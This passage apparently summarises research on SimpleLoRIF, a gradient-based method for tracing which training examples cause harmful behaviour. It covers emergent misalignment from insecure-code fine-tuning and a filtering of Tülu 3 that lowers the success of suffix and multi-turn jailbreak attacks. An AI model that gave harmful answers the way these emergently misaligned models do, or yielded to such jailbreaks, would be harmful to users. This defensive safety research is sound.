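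Reddy and colleagues first tested their method, SimpleLoRIF, on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. SimpleLoRIF compares compressed gradients from the last four blocks of a model's layers. The researchers scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 matched examples of secure code by their similarity to the model's harmful answers. A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, compared with 50% by chance.

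This shows that the gradients carry some information about which data caused the behaviour in at least one of the models, but it doesn't show how much any one example contributed.

They then scored all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3 by their similarity to 43,469 unsafe answers from another dataset. They removed the most similar fifth, about 188,000 examples, and fine-tuned four models on the rest, with three random seeds each. The table shows how often an attack got a harmful answer by adding an optimized string of tokens to a harmful request.

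| Training data | Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | Llama, 1 billion | Olmo, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tülu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
| Random fifth removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| Fifth chosen by a language model judge removed | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| Fifth chosen by the earlier gradient method removed | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
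| Fifth chosen by SimpleLoRIF removed | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

Retraining confirmed the choice of examples as a group. Removing them reduced the attack's success in every model, and by more than removing a random fifth of the data did. A different attack, which approaches the harmful request gradually over a conversation, also succeeded about 3 to 6 percentage points less often than after random removal. Scores on tests of general ability mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data. The gradients came from a separate model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so examples chosen using one model also affected the behaviour of others.

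In the smaller Llama model, the attack's success rate fell steadily to 30.3% as the share of data removed rose to 20%, but it was back up to 39.0% when 40% was removed. The next 20% of the ranking may have contained examples that helped keep the model safe, or the model may have needed more data. Removing a random 40% would help distinguish between these explanations.

Even the top fifth contained examples that look protective. SimpleLoRIF removed about 40% of the examples in two subsets that teach models how to respond to harmful requests, including at least one plain refusal. A refusal and a harmful answer can be about the same subject, so their gradients may be similar even though they teach opposite behaviour. If losing the refusals made the models less safe, removing the other examples must have improved safety by more.

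Length doesn't seem to explain the ranking. The removed examples were clearly shorter than the rest in six of the eleven main subsets, but about as long or longer in the other five.

Reddy and colleagues also looked for patterns in the examples they had removed. In one set of mathematics problems, examples in which a Python program crashed were 1.71 times as common among the removed examples as among those they kept. Story problems and simple requests for code also tended to score highly. The researchers call these patterns only suggestive, because they retrained after removing the whole fifth, not after removing a single kind of example. They propose removing only the examples with crashed programs and checking whether attacks then succeed less often.
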